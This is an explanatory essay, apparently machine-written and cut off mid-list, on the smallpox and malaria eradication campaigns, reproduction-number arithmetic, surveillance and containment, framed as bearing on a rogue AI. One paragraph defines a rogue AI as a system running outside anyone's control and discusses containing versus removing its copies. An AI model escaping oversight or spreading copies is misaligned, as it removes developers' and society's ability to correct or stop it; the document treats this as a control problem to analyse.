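# Eradication versus control: the campaigns against smallpox and malaria, and what they imply for a rogue AI

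## What separates controlling a disease from eradicating it?

A disease under control still infects people, but at a rate the local health service finds tolerable, and the service has to keep working to hold it there. An eradicated disease infects nobody anywhere, so vaccination or spraying can end. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) adds one animal disease, the cattle plague rinderpest, and contrasts these two successes with the failed efforts against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria.

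The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, ran worldwide campaigns against both malaria and smallpox. Its Global Malaria Eradication Programme lasted from 1955 to 1969 and ended with a return to control wherever eradication seemed unachievable. Its Intensified Programme against smallpox began in January 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

### Five levels of success against a disease

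For much of the twentieth century, some doctors used "eradication" to mean the extinction of a microbe, while others meant only the end of transmission in one area. In March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases sorted the possible goals into five levels. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists them with an example of each.

| Level | Result of deliberate effort | Where | Can measures stop? | Example |
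|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Locally | No | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | New cases of the illness fall to zero | A defined area | No | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | New infections with the agent fall to zero | A defined area | No, because the agent can return from outside | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | New infections fall to zero for good | Worldwide | Yes | Smallpox |
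| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Worldwide | Yes | None |

The two kinds of elimination differ because a disease can disappear from a place while the microbe that causes it remains. Polio causes irreversible paralysis in only about one infection in 200, so a country can go some time without a paralysed child while the virus still circulates. The bacterium that causes neonatal tetanus lives in soil and will remain there, but vaccinating mothers and keeping births clean can protect every newborn.

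WHO (2025) defines malaria elimination as the interruption of local transmission of a given malaria parasite in a given area, and adds that measures to prevent its return must continue. To be certified malaria-free by WHO, a country must show three consecutive years without local transmission by mosquitoes. It must also have a working surveillance system and a programme to prevent reintroduction.

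Measles in the United Kingdom shows how a controlled disease can return when vaccination falls. *Herd immunity* (Ashby and Best, 2021) puts the necessary vaccine coverage there at 93 per cent, which the country reached in 1992. For the next ten years it never had more than 500 cases a year, down from hundreds of thousands. Then false claims that the vaccine caused autism drove uptake down to 80 per cent by 2004. Outbreaks followed, and in 2018 the country lost its elimination status. Britain could never safely stop vaccinating, because the virus was still circulating elsewhere.

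A group that included Dowdle met in Atlanta in June 1998 and proposed dropping the term "elimination" and speaking instead of eradication in a defined area. According to CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, the two words are synonymous in many languages, and many people at the preceding conference had found the distinction hard to convey. WHO did not adopt the proposal, and its current malaria glossary keeps both terms. The overlap still matters when reading older documents, because a country that had "eradicated" malaria in the 1960s had, in today's terms, eliminated it.

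### How the two infections travel

Smallpox spread directly from person to person, mostly through close contact with a patient. No animal carried the virus. Patients either died or recovered, and those who recovered were immune. The disease could therefore persist only through an unbroken chain of recent human cases.

Malaria needs two hosts. Its cause is a group of single-celled parasites, *Plasmodium*, which female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry between people. Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, break the cycle into four steps:

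1. An infected mosquito bites a person and passes on the parasite.
2. The parasite multiplies in the person until there is enough of it in the blood to infect another mosquito.
3. An uninfected mosquito bites that person and takes the parasite in.
4. The parasite develops inside the mosquito until it reaches the salivary glands, ready for the next bite.

The fourth step takes time, so a mosquito that dies too soon infects nobody. In the second step, two of the parasite species, *P. vivax* and *P. ovale*, can leave dormant forms in the liver. These usually stay dormant for three weeks to a year and can bring the infection back without a new bite.

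### The arithmetic of stopping transmission

Whether an infection spreads or dies out depends on how many new infections each case causes. Epidemiologists start from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures. If R0 is 5, one case leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125.

Now suppose that a proportion *p* of the population is immune, and that people mix at random. Of the five people whom a patient would have infected, a share *p* cannot catch the disease. The number of new infections per case falls to

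R = R0 × (1 − *p*).

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Setting R0 × (1 − *p*) < 1 and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − 1/R0.

With R0 = 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, four of the five people each case would otherwise infect are immune, so each case causes one new case and the number of cases stays level. Above 80 per cent, it falls. Eradication therefore doesn't require protecting the whole population. If it did, eradicating a disease by vaccine would be close to hopeless. The threshold rises with R0. Ashby and Best give measles an R0 of 12 to 18, which puts its threshold at 92 to 94 per cent.

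In *Herd Immunity*, Fine, Eames and Heymann go through what the simple formula, 1 − 1/R0, leaves out about real populations, starting with vaccines that do not always work. If a vaccine blocks transmission in only a fraction E of those who receive it, the coverage needed rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. For R0 = 5 and a vaccine that works nine times in ten, that is 89 per cent, and if the vaccine works less than eight times in ten, vaccinating everybody is not enough. The formula also leaves out clustering. When unvaccinated people live and mix together, the disease can spread among them even though the country as a whole is past the threshold. Fine and colleagues advise managers to distrust target figures and aim to vaccinate everyone, knowing that they will fall short.

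A programme that gets R only just below 1 also has to keep it there much longer to eradicate the disease than one that gets R far lower. Starting from 1,000 cases, the expected number falls below one after 10 generations of infection at R = 0.5, but takes about 24 at R = 0.75.

For malaria the same logic holds, but the mosquito enters the sum. Ronald Ross, the British doctor who proved in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit the parasite, published a mathematical model in 1908 from which it followed that malaria would die out below a critical ratio of mosquitoes to people. It was not necessary to kill every mosquito. In the 1950s George Macdonald, director of the Ross Institute, turned this line of work into a reproduction number for malaria. In the notation of Smith and colleagues it can be built up from the patient outwards:

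- A patient stays infectious for 1/*r* days and receives *ma* bites a day, where *m* is the number of mosquitoes per person and *a* the number of people each mosquito bites daily.
- A share *c* of those bites infects the mosquito.
- With a daily death rate *g*, a share *e*^(−*gv*) of the infected mosquitoes survives the *v* days that the parasite needs to develop.
- Each survivor bites another *a*/*g* people on average, and a share *b* of these bites passes the infection on.

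Multiplied together, these give

R0 = *m a*² *b c e*^(−*gv*) / (*r g*).

The death rate *g* appears twice, once in the exponent, so an insecticide that shortens the lives of adult mosquitoes can, at least in theory, reduce R0 much more than one that only reduces their numbers. Halving the number of mosquitoes halves R0. But if a parasite needs ten days to develop and 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 per cent of them live long enough to become infectious. If daily survival falls to 60 per cent, only 0.6 per cent do, and they have far less time left to bite anyone, so R0 falls by a factor of about 280.

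R0 also explains why measures can stop only after eradication. Vaccination and spraying lower R for as long as they continue, but they do not change R0. If a country eliminates a disease and then stops its measures, R rises back towards R0 as insecticide wears off or as children are born without immunity. One infected traveller can then restart the sequence of 1, 5, 25. After eradication, R0 may be as high as ever, but there are no cases left anywhere to start an outbreak.

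### Campaign or policy: the dispute before 1955

Malariologists were arguing about whether malaria called for a decisive campaign long before anyone could do this arithmetic with real numbers. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, divide the experts of the early twentieth century roughly into two camps. Ross, William Gorgas (who directed mosquito control during the building of the Panama Canal) and Malcolm Watson (who worked in Malaya) favoured large campaigns against mosquitoes, or mass treatment with drugs, to solve the problem quickly. The League of Nations' Malaria Commission and the Italian and Dutch schools of malariologists wanted programmes designed for each locality, which would slowly build up treatment and sanitation while improving health and economic life.

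The campaigners had the more striking results. In the Canal Zone, malaria fell from 821 cases per 1,000 people in 1906 to 76 in 1913. By 1940 Brazil had eliminated *Anopheles gambiae*, a very efficient African carrier that had reached the country by accident. But *Evidence and strategies for malaria prevention and control* (Gachelin, Garner and colleagues, 2018) notes that the work in Panama partly pushed the disease out of the Zone into neighbouring populations.

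The gradualists' evidence was not much clearer. Italy's main instrument was *bonifica*, the reclamation of marshland, to which the state later added housing, quinine and the killing of mosquito larvae. An Italian official reported that between 1900 and 1923 the malaria death rate fell from 500 to 63 per million a year in reclaimed areas, while it stayed at about 400 elsewhere. The Dutch entomologist Nicolaas Swellengrebel, a leading member of the League's commission, found no convincing proof that reclamation itself had caused the drop. Malaria had been declining in Italy for fifty years, for many reasons, and nobody had run a controlled comparison.

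Swellengrebel's own method, "species sanitation", was to find which mosquito carried malaria in a given place and spoil only that species' breeding sites. On the north coast of Java, where the carrier bred in brackish fish ponds, the share of people with swollen spleens (a common sign of malaria) fell between twofold and tenfold from 1925 to 1932. The idea came from Watson, which suggests that the two camps were less separate than their labels make them seem. Watson had cleared jungle in Malaya to deprive one carrier of shade, and hospital admissions for malaria fell, although the clearing also created habitat for another carrier that preferred sun.

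Sardinia's experience illustrates what worried the gradualists. In 1899 Claudio Fermi attacked the mosquitoes on the prison island of Asinara with petroleum, insecticide powder and muslin screens. New malaria cases among the island's residents fell from 40 the year before to none. Fermi then used the method in the city of Sassari and declared the city free of mosquitoes. By 1924 Sassari was so malarious again that the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, opened a research station there. Success on a small island had not carried over to a city with open surroundings, where mosquito control could never stop. The League's commission compared methods across Europe in 1925 and concluded that none had proved effective and stable enough to count as the answer.

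By 1939 this was the prevailing view in public health. The American malariologist Mark Boyd summarized it as "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". Boyd thought that "spasmodic effort" could neither achieve control nor maintain it, and that a programme had to be modest enough for a country to sustain over many years. WHO (2020) placed his sentence at the head of a report by its advisory group on malaria eradication.

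DDT overturned the consensus. Before the Second World War, killing mosquitoes indoors meant spraying the walls every week with an extract of pyrethrum flowers, whereas DDT needed only one or two applications a year. Early national programmes found that DDT could interrupt transmission, and that malaria did not always come back when the spraying stopped. Macdonald's mathematics gave a reason to expect this. At the World Health Assembly of 1955, critics doubted that the method would work in vast areas with poor roads and no health services. They also feared that people would lose their immunity while protected, and be vulnerable if the protection later lapsed. The Assembly approved the eradication campaign by an overwhelming majority.

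In 1956 WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria defined control and eradication in a way that reflected the new outlook. Control meant measures of indefinite duration that reduce the number of cases. Eradication meant ending transmission and removing the reservoir of infective people in a "campaign limited in time", carried out so perfectly that transmission would not resume afterwards. This is the opposite of Boyd's sentence. Some officials were scornful of control. A regional director of UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, called it "a primitive technique" and said it differed from eradication as night differs from day.

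Unlike the Dahlem definition of eradication, the 1956 definition does not include the word "worldwide". A country could meet it and stop spraying while its neighbours still had malaria. The Dahlem levels class that situation as elimination, which requires continued measures. The committee did ask for surveillance to catch the last cases, but as Nájera and colleagues point out, nobody at the time had a clear idea of how to organise it.

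The word "containment" can also mislead, because it was part of eradicating smallpox but, applied to a rogue AI, it describes a policy closer to disease control. In the smallpox programme, "surveillance and containment" meant finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them, with the aim of leaving no case behind. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and of society and runs outside anyone's effective control. Containing it means limiting its spread and the harm it does while some copies continue to exist. The counterpart of eradication or extinction is removal, which means ending every running copy of the system and securing or destroying every stored one.

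## How was smallpox eradicated?

In 1959 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, resolved to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had proposed the idea a year earlier, on returning to WHO after years of absence. In an interview published as *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later directed the programme, said other countries were so pleased to have the Soviet Union back that they approved the programme by acclamation, but they did not fund it. Until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer working on smallpox in Geneva and four or five in the field, while the malaria campaign absorbed a fifth or more of all WHO's money. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), quotes a Soviet delegate who complained that malaria had become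 WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox a "foster child".

Most countries measured their progress by how many vaccinations they performed. Several reported vaccinating half or more of their people every year and still had a great deal of smallpox, because the vaccine was poor and nobody supervised the vaccinators. Although the programme was weak, the number of countries where smallpox spread continuously still fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in early 1967. This considerable progress is easy to miss in a history written largely by leaders of the later phase.

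In 1966 WHO's Director-General, Marcelino Candau, asked for $2.4 million for smallpox as a separate item on top of the regular budget, which would force delegates to show whether they meant their own resolutions. The industrialised countries, which paid most of the bill, objected to the increase. The Assembly rejected a smaller French proposal and then an American compromise before approving the full sum by 60 votes to 26, two more than the required two-thirds majority. The money came to less than $60,000 a year for each of the 41 countries due to take part. Candau expected eradication to fail. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) repeats the story that he wanted an American director so that the Americans would take the blame.

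When the Intensified Programme began in January 1967, 10 to 15 million people a year were catching smallpox in 31 countries or territories, and perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of them died. Health authorities heard of fewer than 5 per cent of the cases, according to the obituary *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017). Under the plan that Henderson, an American, had helped to draft, every country was to start with both a vaccination campaign that would leave at least 80 per cent of people immune and a weekly count of cases, with a team to contain each outbreak. The goal was zero cases within ten years.

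### A vaccine that survived the journey

Liquid smallpox vaccine lost its strength within days in the heat. In the 1950s Leslie Collier, of the Lister Institute in England, worked out how to freeze-dry vaccine in large quantities, so that it lasted more than a month at 37°C. But few laboratories had mastered the method. When Dutch and Canadian laboratories began to test batches from around the world, fewer than 10 per cent met the accepted standard, according to Henderson (2013), in *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication*. Even established producers in rich countries supplied some bad batches, because many governments let manufacturers test their own product. Some laboratory directors refused to send samples, and senior WHO staff had to appeal to their governments.

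WHO responded with a production manual and visiting consultants, and UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines. By 1973 all the vaccine in use met the standard, and developing countries were making more than 80 per cent of it.

The bifurcated needle has two prongs that hold a small drop of vaccine between them, and the vaccinator pricks it into the skin. It needed only a quarter of the usual dose. A new vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day, and more than 95 per cent of the vaccinations succeeded. Since a successful vaccination leaves a scar, inspectors could check a team's claims by counting scars. The programme usually required scars on more than 80 per cent of the people in an area, and later required them on 80 per cent of the children.

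Good vaccine was enough by itself in some places. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up any system for containing outbreaks.

### Surveillance and containment, step by step

WHO's first handbook for the programme gave seven pages to containment. They included advice, copied from a textbook, to disinfect a patient's letters by ironing each page on both sides. As Fenner and colleagues admit in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, the people who wrote the handbook had no practical experience of containing outbreaks. Field teams developed the method as they went. With the elements that Lane (2006) lists in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, it ran as follows:

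1. **Report.** Every health unit sends in a weekly report, even if it has seen no cases. Because these reports miss most cases, teams also visit markets and schools, hold up a picture of a child with smallpox, and ask who has seen such a rash. Children aged 8 to 12 usually knew of cases up to ten kilometres away.
2. **Trace.** The team asks the patient and the family where the infection came from and whom the patient has met since falling ill. The first answer can lead to an outbreak that nobody has reported, and the second to the people who may fall ill next.
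3. **Isolate.** The patient stays at home with a vaccinated carer. Hospitals mixed smallpox patients with others and let visitors come and go, so programme staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals".
4. **Vaccinate around the case.** Close contacts come first, since vaccination within about three days of exposure can still prevent the disease. Next come the contacts' own contacts, often the whole village, in case the team has missed somebody or a vaccination has failed. Teams returned at night for villagers who spent the day at market or in the fields.
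5. **Search again.** Somebody watches the contacts and isolates any who develop a fever, while the team looks for cases it has missed.

From 1974 the programme set targets for speed. Teams were to discover 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first patient falling ill, and begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. No new case was to appear more than 17 days after containment began. A later case suggested that somebody had caught the disease after the team arrived.

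### Eastern Nigeria and the change of strategy

The idea of containing outbreaks first grew out of a shortage of supplies. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor with the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), was training staff in Nigeria's Eastern Region while he waited for the vehicles and equipment for a mass vaccination campaign. Early in December a missionary told him of smallpox in a small village. Using borrowed transport, his team vaccinated people in the village and along the nearby roads, and the outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries who had their own radio network helped find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases. The team stopped both within three weeks by vaccinating only household and village contacts.

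The team had expected many more outbreaks in the area but found none. According to *Western and Central Africa*, the official history's chapter on the region, they investigated and learned that the last recorded epidemic there was in 1950, although few people living away from the roads had been vaccinated since. The virus had arrived from the Northern Region five months earlier and spread slowly south, sometimes passing through four generations of cases inside a single family compound.

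Foege's team then appointed an officer in each of the region's three provinces to collect weekly reports and radio them to the capital, Enugu. Most of the cases were near the northern border. The team began vaccinating there and reached 46,500 people in one week in the town of Abakaliki. In June 1967 it ran a mass campaign in and around Enugu, the last known focus of infection. By the end of that month transmission appeared to have stopped. Only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people had received the vaccine in six months. The region had meanwhile seceded as Biafra, and war soon interrupted the work.

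This fieldwork had no comparison area. Its most famous figure, 750,000 vaccinations, can mislead because many were given in mass campaigns, though these targeted places with known cases. Most of the Eastern Region also seems to have caught smallpox repeatedly from the north rather than sustaining it, which made the region easier to clear. The outbreak in Abakaliki was a separate argument for containment. According to Lane, an independent survey found that the campaign had effectively vaccinated 88 per cent of the town, yet 33 cases followed.

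In June 1968 Foege proposed that the whole region give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. Smallpox was rarest there in September and October, and any chain of infection that a team broke in those months could not grow into a dry-season epidemic. Every country except Nigeria adopted the plan in July. Nigeria, which was in the middle of a civil war, preferred to finish its mass vaccination first and used visiting epidemiologists for containment.

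In the nine countries with smallpox that year, active searching found 5 per cent of known cases between January and June. By November it was finding 68 per cent. The monthly total of known cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September, because teams were finding cases that would have gone unreported, and then fell steadily. The region's last known case occurred in the spring of 1970.

Seventeen of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox within two years of January 1967. Seven of the 21 had reported no cases in 1966, so the figure slightly overstates the programme's success. But the other 14 included some of the poorest and most heavily infected countries in the world, and Henderson recalled that the speed of progress "stunned everyone".

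### One goal, many programmes

WHO could not give orders to national health ministries. Henderson's unit in Geneva had at most ten people and relied on persuasion, small sums of money and constant travel. The malaria campaign had prescribed a separate national service with set duties for staff at every level, but the smallpox planners set a goal and some principles and left each country to design its own programme. Foege described the result as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth", as quoted in Cohen's review of 118 publications on the campaign.

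This freedom allowed good ideas to spread between countries. Indonesian teams discovered how much schoolchildren knew, and other countries copied them. WHO also changed its advice, first from vaccinating at least 80 per cent of the population to vaccinating everybody, and then to concentrating on the places where the disease was spreading. Much of the evidence for these changes came from research that senior WHO officials had thought unnecessary in 1966 because they believed enough was known about smallpox.

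The campaign also bent rules to stay flexible. WHO advanced cash to field staff to buy petrol or pay rewards without waiting for a ministry, although in many areas few people could write the receipts that the accountants wanted. According to Henderson's obituary, when a WHO regional office was slow, he sent supplies directly to the country that had requested them and forwarded the paperwork afterwards.

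The lack of central authority caused problems. Some countries kept using vaccine they knew was substandard. In one of the largest countries, the national directorate had only one professional until 1972. Governments would readily hire hundreds more vaccinators but resisted adding one or two senior supervisors, and Fenner and colleagues think the shortage of senior supervisors was the programme's main handicap.

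### Bangladesh and India

East Pakistan had stopped smallpox transmission by 1970, but after the war in which it became Bangladesh, returning refugees brought the disease back on a large scale in 1972. That same year, Botswana had an epidemic after cases were imported from South Africa, and WHO confirmed that Iran and Iraq had also been reinfected. By late 1973, special campaigns had eliminated smallpox from all of these countries except Bangladesh. The disease also remained endemic in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Ethiopia.

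Neither vaccination nor simple containment had stopped smallpox in northern India. Immunity was high, but the population was dense, and health staff often suppressed reports of cases. The reports they did send up the hierarchy were delayed at every office. Infected people also travelled long distances. Of the 6,227 Indian outbreaks that investigators traced to a source in 1974–1975, 18 per cent had come from another state, whereas in Ethiopia only 2 per cent came from another region.

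In the summer of 1973 Indian and WHO staff therefore decided to stop relying on reports and search for cases. More than 120,000 health workers, most of them borrowed from other programmes, took part in each national search. Each worker covered one to three villages a day, on foot or by bicycle, so searching a whole state took seven to ten days. At first the searchers questioned the people most likely to know of cases, such as headmen, postmen, teachers and customers at tea-shops. From the autumn of 1974, when there were fewer outbreaks to contain, they went to every house, and on every tenth one they put up a notice offering a reward for reporting a case.

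The first search found thousands of unknown cases. Supervisors reported that 90 per cent of villages had been covered, but separate teams checked and found that the true figure was less than half. From then on, independent assessors visited between 5 and 20 per cent of localities after each search, calling on 3 million households each time. If workers had missed more than 15 per cent of the villages in an area, they had to search all of it again. Once smallpox became rare, searchers also had to report chickenpox and measles. These diseases were always present, so an area with no reported rashes had probably not been searched properly.

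India had its last case just over 18 months after the first search. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and Nepal and Bangladesh followed in 1975. In Bangladesh, health workers lived in each infected village for nearly two weeks, and guards stood outside the houses of isolated patients.

Containment teams did some of this work by force. The historian Paul Greenough collected participants' accounts in a 1995 article on coercion in the South Asian campaign. The accounts describe teams in India and Bangladesh entering houses against the occupants' will and vaccinating people who resisted. The campaign also used gentler pressure, including paying families of beggars in India to stay in isolation. Cohen lists hostile reactions to compulsory vaccination among the programme's problems, and discouraging it among the solutions. The accounts show that teams used force but not how often, so nobody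 can say whether the last chains of infection would have ended without it.

### Ethiopia, Somalia and the last case

In late 1975 the programme moved its staff and money to Ethiopia, the last country with endemic smallpox. Malaria officials there had blocked a smallpox programme until 1971. The country had few roads or health services and was in a civil war. Its form of the disease, variola minor, was mild and frightened people less. Teams of two, typically an Ethiopian health officer and a foreign volunteer, asked about cases at weekly markets, which people walked 10 or 15 miles to reach. One epidemiologist, Ciro de Quadros, documented 26,000 cases when official reports gave a few hundred a year. The programme used local volunteers and helicopters to contain the last Ethiopian outbreak, in the Ogaden desert, in August 1976.

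By then refugees and war had carried the virus into Somalia, where officials refused to report cases until there was an epidemic. Searchers carrying vaccine walked 50 to 150 kilometres at a time, looking for groups of nomads. They gave each group's leader a card recording when and where a team had last seen the group. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, an unvaccinated hospital employee in the port of Merca, fell ill on 26 October 1977, ten years, nine months and 26 days after the Intensified Programme began.

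The smallpox campaign could easily have failed. In February 1976 Henderson warned a WHO regional director that there was no money for Ethiopia beyond April or May. In *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the official history, Fenner and colleagues judge that the gap between success and failure in a number of national programmes was "a narrow one", and that unpredictable political events often closed it. Henderson wrote that the programme had won "by a very narrow margin", against a disease more susceptible to eradication than any other. These judgements are more credible because they come from people who had every reason to celebrate their own competence.

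### How WHO established that smallpox was gone

Countries would stop vaccinating only if they trusted one another's claims to be free of smallpox, and some governments had hidden cases. In 1971 WHO decided to send independent commissions of scientists to each country where the disease had been endemic, at least two years after its last known case. The commissioners had to decide whether local surveillance would have detected any remaining smallpox, and they could ask for more work if they were not satisfied.

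Each country first had to compile a report of its evidence, which gave officials a reason to keep searching when they would rather have spent the money elsewhere. But interest faded, and by 1976 surveillance in western and central Africa had decayed so far that every country there needed a special programme before its commission could visit. Part of the work was surveying people for pockmarks, the facial scars smallpox leaves, to check for cases missed since the supposed last one.

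Indonesia set a useful precedent in 1974 by telling its commission that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. WHO deliberately included sceptics among the members. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission of scientists from 20 countries then reviewed the worldwide evidence and asked for further studies where access had been limited. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated, although some laboratories still held the virus.

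### Vaccination or containment: which deserves the credit?

Foege and Henderson both used mass vaccination and containment but weighed them differently. In 1968 Foege proposed giving outbreaks priority over the mass campaign. Others went further and wanted to stop mass vaccination altogether. According to his obituary, Henderson embraced Foege's strategy as vastly better than indiscriminate vaccination. But in Henderson and Klepac, he later described a stable vaccine of assured quality as "even more critical" than surveillance and containment.

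Lane argues for containment. Mali eliminated smallpox after vaccinating only 51 per cent of its people. In Sierra Leone, which had the highest reported incidence in Africa, seven of 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to begin. Three districts of West Java used different strategies. Bogor only contained outbreaks, Bandung also vaccinated people whom earlier campaigns had missed, and Tjirebon vaccinated those people first and contained outbreaks afterwards. The results convinced the Indonesian authorities that containment worked better. But the comparison arose by chance, and Lane gives no case numbers for the three districts.

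Henderson could point to Europe, China, the Soviet Union and most of the Americas, a much larger part of the world, where smallpox had been eliminated before 1967. Many of these places had used fragile liquid vaccine and had no surveillance programme. The West African figures don't separate the effects of the two methods either. Before Foege's plan took effect, reported cases had already fallen from 4,071 in the first five months of 1967 to 2,312 in the same months of 1968. Afterwards the teams vaccinated faster, reaching 33 million people in 1969 alone.

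Containment adds one factor to the formula for R, which helps to explain why each side had so many successes to cite. If *p* is again the immune share of the population, and containment independently prevents a share *q* of the infections that patients would still have caused, each case leads to

R = R0 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

new cases. Take an infection with an R0 of 5. If 60 per cent of people are immune and nobody contains outbreaks, R is 2 and the disease spreads. If containment prevents 60 per cent of infections and nobody is immune, R is again 2. With both, it is 0.8, and the disease dies out. A country with very high coverage could do without containment, and one where smallpox spread slowly could get by with patchy coverage. Northern India needed both. Vaccination had left it with plenty of smallpox, but the search teams of 1973–1975 were working in a population that was already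 largely immune.

How large *q* can be depends on how many contacts the teams find in time. In 2002 Edward Kaplan and colleagues modelled a terrorist attack with smallpox and concluded that mass vaccination would work better than containment. They assumed that teams would find only half of a patient's contacts and that patients would infect others before they had symptoms. Lane objects that neither assumption fits what happened in the field. Lane also cites several models with assumptions closer to that experience, and in these containment did better in almost every scenario.

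## How was malaria supposed to be eradicated, and how far did the campaign get?

The smallpox programme could vaccinate people and contain outbreaks, but the malaria campaign had no vaccine and relied almost entirely on indoor residual spraying. Workers coated the inside walls of houses with a long-lasting insecticide, usually DDT, which killed mosquitoes resting there.

### How a sprayed wall interrupts transmission

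A female *Anopheles* needs blood every third or fourth day to lay eggs. The planners assumed that it bites people indoors at night and then rests on a wall. Malagón, in *Malaria eradication in Mexico* (2008), reconstructs what they expected to happen after a village's houses were sprayed with DDT. Within a week, every adult mosquito would come indoors for blood, land on a wall and die. Larvae already in the water would go on producing adults for 20 to 30 days, and these would die the same way. The DDT would stay potent for about five months, long enough to kill any stragglers. Parasites would then remain only in people's blood, and they would die out by themselves if nobody caught a new infection. *P. falciparum*, the deadliest species, lasts six months to a year in an untreated person, and *P. vivax* usually lasts a year to eighteen months.

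Spraying walls with DDT can stop transmission without killing every mosquito, because the parasite needs about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone. A mosquito that feeds every three days will rest on a wall four times in that period. If the DDT kills half of the mosquitoes at each rest, one in 16 will survive all four, and fewer once other causes of death are counted. Conditions in real villages were always less regular than in this example.

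### Macdonald's argument for attacking adult mosquitoes

Macdonald's formula for R0 gives the size of this effect:

R0 = *m a*² *b c e*^(−*gv*) / (*r g*).

Spraying raises *g*, the daily death rate of mosquitoes, so that fewer outlive the *v* days in which the parasite develops. The other terms stand for the number of mosquitoes (*m*), their bites on people (*a*), the chances of infection (*b* and *c*) and patients' recovery (*r*). (Many authors write *μ* for *g* and *n* for *v*.)

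If a share *p* of mosquitoes survives each day, then *g* = −ln *p*, and the part of the formula that depends on survival becomes *p*^*v* / (−ln *p*). This is the average number of days a newly infected mosquito spends alive and infectious. The table gives this number for a parasite that needs 12 days to develop.

| | Daily survival 0.9 | Daily survival 0.7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mosquitoes that live 12 days | 28.2% | 1.4% | 20-fold |
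| Average remaining life of those that do | 9.5 days | 2.8 days | 3.4-fold |
| Infectious days per infected mosquito | 2.68 | 0.039 | 69-fold |

With everything else fixed, R0 therefore falls 69-fold. In a place where it had been 20, each case would now lead to only 0.3 new ones, and malaria would die out. Halving the number of mosquitoes would lower R0 only to 10. A programme that only reduced mosquito numbers would have to eliminate more than 98 per cent of them to match the spraying. Even an imperfect insecticide can bring survival down this far, since walls that kill half of the mosquitoes every third day lower daily survival from 0.9 to about 0.71.

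The formula may understate the effect of shortening mosquitoes' lives. Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016), in *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, point out that if mosquitoes die younger, fewer are alive at any moment and they lay fewer eggs, so *m* falls as well. They calculate that under common conditions, halving mosquitoes' average lifespan would cut transmission more than 16-fold. They also note that Macdonald's analysis helped justify the campaign before anyone knew whether eradication was technically, operationally or financially achievable.

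### What had to be true of the mosquitoes

The formula doesn't account for where mosquitoes rest, but spraying raises *g* only if the mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on sprayed surfaces. If even a small share rest elsewhere, spraying reduces transmission much less. Suppose that one mosquito in ten rests outdoors and keeps its daily survival of 0.9, while survival among the other nine drops to 0.7. Transmission then falls about ninefold instead of 69-fold, because the outdoor mosquitoes alone maintain a tenth of the original amount. Where R0 was 20, each case still leads to more than two others, and spraying the walls again would make little difference. Mosquitoes in southern Mexico did avoid contact with the insecticide. According to Nájera and colleagues, the campaign recognised that it had "problem areas" only after investigators had confirmed this behaviour in the mid-1960s.

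Transmission also depends on whom the mosquitoes bite. The term *a* counts only bites on people, and it is squared because a mosquito has to bite two people, one to pick up the parasite and another to pass it on. A species that took half its blood from cattle would transmit a quarter as much malaria as one that fed only on people.

Smith and colleagues list other simplifications that these models share. Bites fall randomly and evenly on everybody, there is one species of mosquito, nobody moves in or out, and mosquitoes die at the same rate at every age. Assuming even biting makes eradication look easier than it is. People who are bitten much more than their neighbours are more likely both to catch malaria and to infect mosquitoes, so they can sustain transmission even where R, calculated from averages, is below 1. Assuming a fixed death rate probably makes eradication look harder than it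 is. *Mosquito survival from mark–recapture studies releasing at known age* describes growing evidence that the death rate changes with age, and Brady and colleagues expect that shortening mosquitoes' lives would matter even more in a model that allowed for ageing.

### Four phases, with a number for ending the spraying

Macdonald also helped to write the plan. He was rapporteur of the 1956 report in which WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria set out four phases. Hay, Smith and Snow (2008), in *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission*, reconstruct how they were meant to work:

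1. **Preparation**, for a year or two. Surveyors measure the parasite rate, which is the share of people with parasites in their blood, to judge whether spraying could stop transmission within three or four years. If it could, staff list every house and plan the spraying.
2. **Attack**, for three or four years. Teams spray all the houses. The plan allowed 12 to 18 months to interrupt transmission, and up to two and a half years more for the last *P. vivax* infections to disappear.
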